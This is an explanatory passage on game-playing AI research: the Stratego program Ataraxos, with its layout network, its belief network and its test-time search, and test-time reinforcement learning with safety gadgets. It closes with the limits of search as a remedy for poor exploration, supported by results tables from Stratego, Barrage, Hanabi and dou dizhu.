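The program takes large steps while the pull is strong and small steps once it is weak, because large steps under a weak pull can cause the cycling that magnetic mirror descent is meant to prevent. Sokota and colleagues compare the pull to a reserve of energy. When they weakened it too quickly, the program improved fast at first, but then its policy became nearly deterministic. It stopped learning and was often easy to exploit. When they weakened the pull too slowly, the program stayed underdeveloped.

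The layout network places the 40 pieces one square at a time, and its entropy bonus covers the whole layout, not just the next piece. If a win counts 1 and a loss −1, a layout ten times rarer than average earns an extra 0.23 in the first round of training and about 0.009 at the end. Early in training, the network can therefore keep using an unusual layout despite quite a few losses. The finished program places its strong pieces near the front and its flag in a back corner more often than people do.

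In a single run, Sokota and colleagues replaced this network with purely random layouts. The program's progress flattened, partly because random layouts are weak and partly because the move network adapted to opponents whose layouts made no sense. Stored starting positions can cause the same distortion.

### Ataraxos: search in play

After self-play ends, Sokota and colleagues train the belief network on games played by the final program. The network predicts the opponent's hidden pieces one by one. Before each move, Ataraxos does the following.

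1. It samples arrangements of the hidden pieces from the belief network, about 1,000 divided by the number of legal moves.
2. It tries every legal move under every sampled arrangement, and lets the move network play both sides for the next 39 moves.
3. It averages the predicted results for each candidate move, which gives a value q.
4. It makes one more training-style update, for the present decision only, and draws its move from the result:

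new probability of a move is proportional to [ exp(q) × ρ^α × π^β ]^(1/(α+β))

Here π is the move's probability under the move network, and ρ is its probability under the simple random policy. The weights are α = 0.002 and β = 0.02.

The formula shows how much search can raise the probability of a neglected move. Suppose the network plays its favorite move 90% of the time and another move once in a thousand games, and ρ is the same for both. The two become equally likely if the neglected move's playout value is 0.14 higher, which is about 7 percentage points in winning chances. For a move the network would play once in a million games, the gap has to be 0.27, and epsilon-greedy play would never gather evidence of such gaps.

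The whole search takes about 1.3 seconds a move. Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. He had three weeks and knew that the program would not adapt to him. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 games against attendees.

Training cost less than $8,000 and used 163 million games. DeepNash needed 5.5 billion games and computation that Sokota and colleagues estimate cost $3 million to $4.5 million. DeepNash also lost 9 of 28 games at the 2023 world championship, which suggests that its earlier online ranking overstated its strength. The two programs have never played each other because DeepNash's code no longer runs.

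Sokota and colleagues tested the same kind of program with and without search in four games, including Barrage, a short form of Stratego with eight pieces a side.

| Game and measure | Network alone | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Stratego, Elo points | 2,095 | 2,218 |
| Barrage against Niemeijer, 50 games each | 26 wins, 21 losses, 3 draws | 31 wins, 14 losses, 5 draws |
| Hanabi with two players, perfect games | 70% | 78% |
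| Hanabi with five players, perfect games | 27% | 58% |
| Dou dizhu against PerfectDou, points per game | 0.152 | 0.199 |
| Dou dizhu against DouZero, points per game | 0.286 | 0.350 |

Search improved play in every game, although the Barrage difference is small enough to be due to chance. The largest gain came in five-player Hanabi, where every player can search. But most of the strength came from the networks alone. Without search, the Barrage network beat three of the world's top four players, and the dou dizhu network was ahead of both earlier programs.

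### Training on during the game

Ataraxos stops after one update, whereas *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (August 2026) describes programs that keep training the network from the current position for 10 or 30 seconds at each decision. A belief model supplies the hidden information. The program restores its original weights after each game, because changes made for one position otherwise affect its play in others.

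One version assumes that the opponent has followed the trained policy so far, which is unsafe. The other adds an imaginary choice for the opponent, known as a gadget. For each secret it might hold, the opponent can play on or stop and take a fixed payoff equal to the most it could have earned against the original policy.

Suppose player 2 secretly chooses heads or tails, and player 1 then guesses. Player 1 wins one point for guessing heads correctly, two for guessing tails correctly and nothing otherwise. If player 1's trained policy guesses heads half the time, player 2 loses half a point on average with heads and a full point with tails, so player 2 loses those amounts if it stops. If player 1 instead guessed heads 60% of the time, player 2 would stop with heads and lose half a point, but play on with tails and lose only 0.8. Player 1 would gain nothing against heads and do worse against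 tails, so it keeps its trained policy. A wrong belief can't lead player 1 to a more exploitable policy, but it also never finds the equilibrium, which is to guess heads two thirds of the time.

A solution of the game with this added choice is guaranteed to be no more exploitable than the original policy. The guarantee holds only if training reaches the solution and the stopping payoffs, which the program has to estimate, are correct. The unsafe version has a weaker guarantee, the bound on how far a policy can move from a fixed magnet. That bound applies to a single solved game, not to a whole game pieced together from many searches.

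In Battleship, programs that trained during the game won over 80% of their games against programs that did not, even though the opponents had spent the same extra time training from the start of the game. A single update of the kind Ataraxos uses brought only a marginal gain in Battleship. The unsafe version often did better than the gadget version in large games. In small games, where the researchers could compute exploitability, every method improved weak starting policies. However, the gadget version made the strongest policies in Leduc poker and five-card Goofspiel slightly more exploitable, probably because of noise in its estimates.

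### Can search make up for poor exploration?

Search corrects a policy that neglects a good move in the current position. It is much less reliable when the mistake comes later in the game or when the program's beliefs about its opponent are wrong.

The two-move bluff works only if the player makes both bets. Suppose the network rarely makes the second. A program that searches as Ataraxos does evaluates the first bet by letting the network play on from there, so it estimates a loss, as the epsilon-greedy learner did, and never makes the bet. Search at the second decision would find the right move, but the program never reaches that decision. ReBeL does better because its solver changes both decisions together when they are in the same search tree. When they aren't, its random moves during training can take it to the second decision, and the corrected value then feeds back to the first.

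A defender can fold too often because its training opponents rarely bluffed. Suppose an opponent in self-play has a strong hand in one deal in ten and always makes both bets with it. With other hands it makes both bets only by accident, 0.09% of the time. A belief network trained on those games learns that the second bet is a bluff less than 1% of the time. If calling is profitable only when at least a quarter of the bets are bluffs, as with the queen in Kuhn poker, the program folds however many playouts it runs. It would also fold to a person who bluffs every time, although 90% of that person's bets would be bluffs. DeepStack's limits and the gadget guard against this error because they don't depend on how the opponent has played.

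Sokota and colleagues trained the belief network with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, to help it cope better with positions that only unfamiliar opponents produce. They also measured how much the search depends on its parts.

| Stratego search | Elo |
|---|---|
| No search | 2,095 |
| Full search | 2,218 |
| 10 moves ahead instead of 40 | 2,189 |
| Hidden pieces guessed as if the opponent moved at random | 2,148 |
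| No pull toward the move network's policy | 1,733 |

Without the pull toward its own network, the searching program was 362 Elo points weaker than the network alone, which corresponds to an expected score of about 11% against it. Sokota and colleagues explain that the search then adapts to quirks of the simulated network that other opponents don't share. The pull prevents this by keeping the program close to a policy that self-play produced, along with any mistakes in that policy.

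None of these experiments trains a policy with deliberately poor exploration and then adds search, so it is unknown how much search can compensate for poor exploration. The weak policies that improved in the test-time experiments were weak because they were early in their training. KataGo searches during both training and play but still lost to the encircling tactic, which suggests that search has limits.
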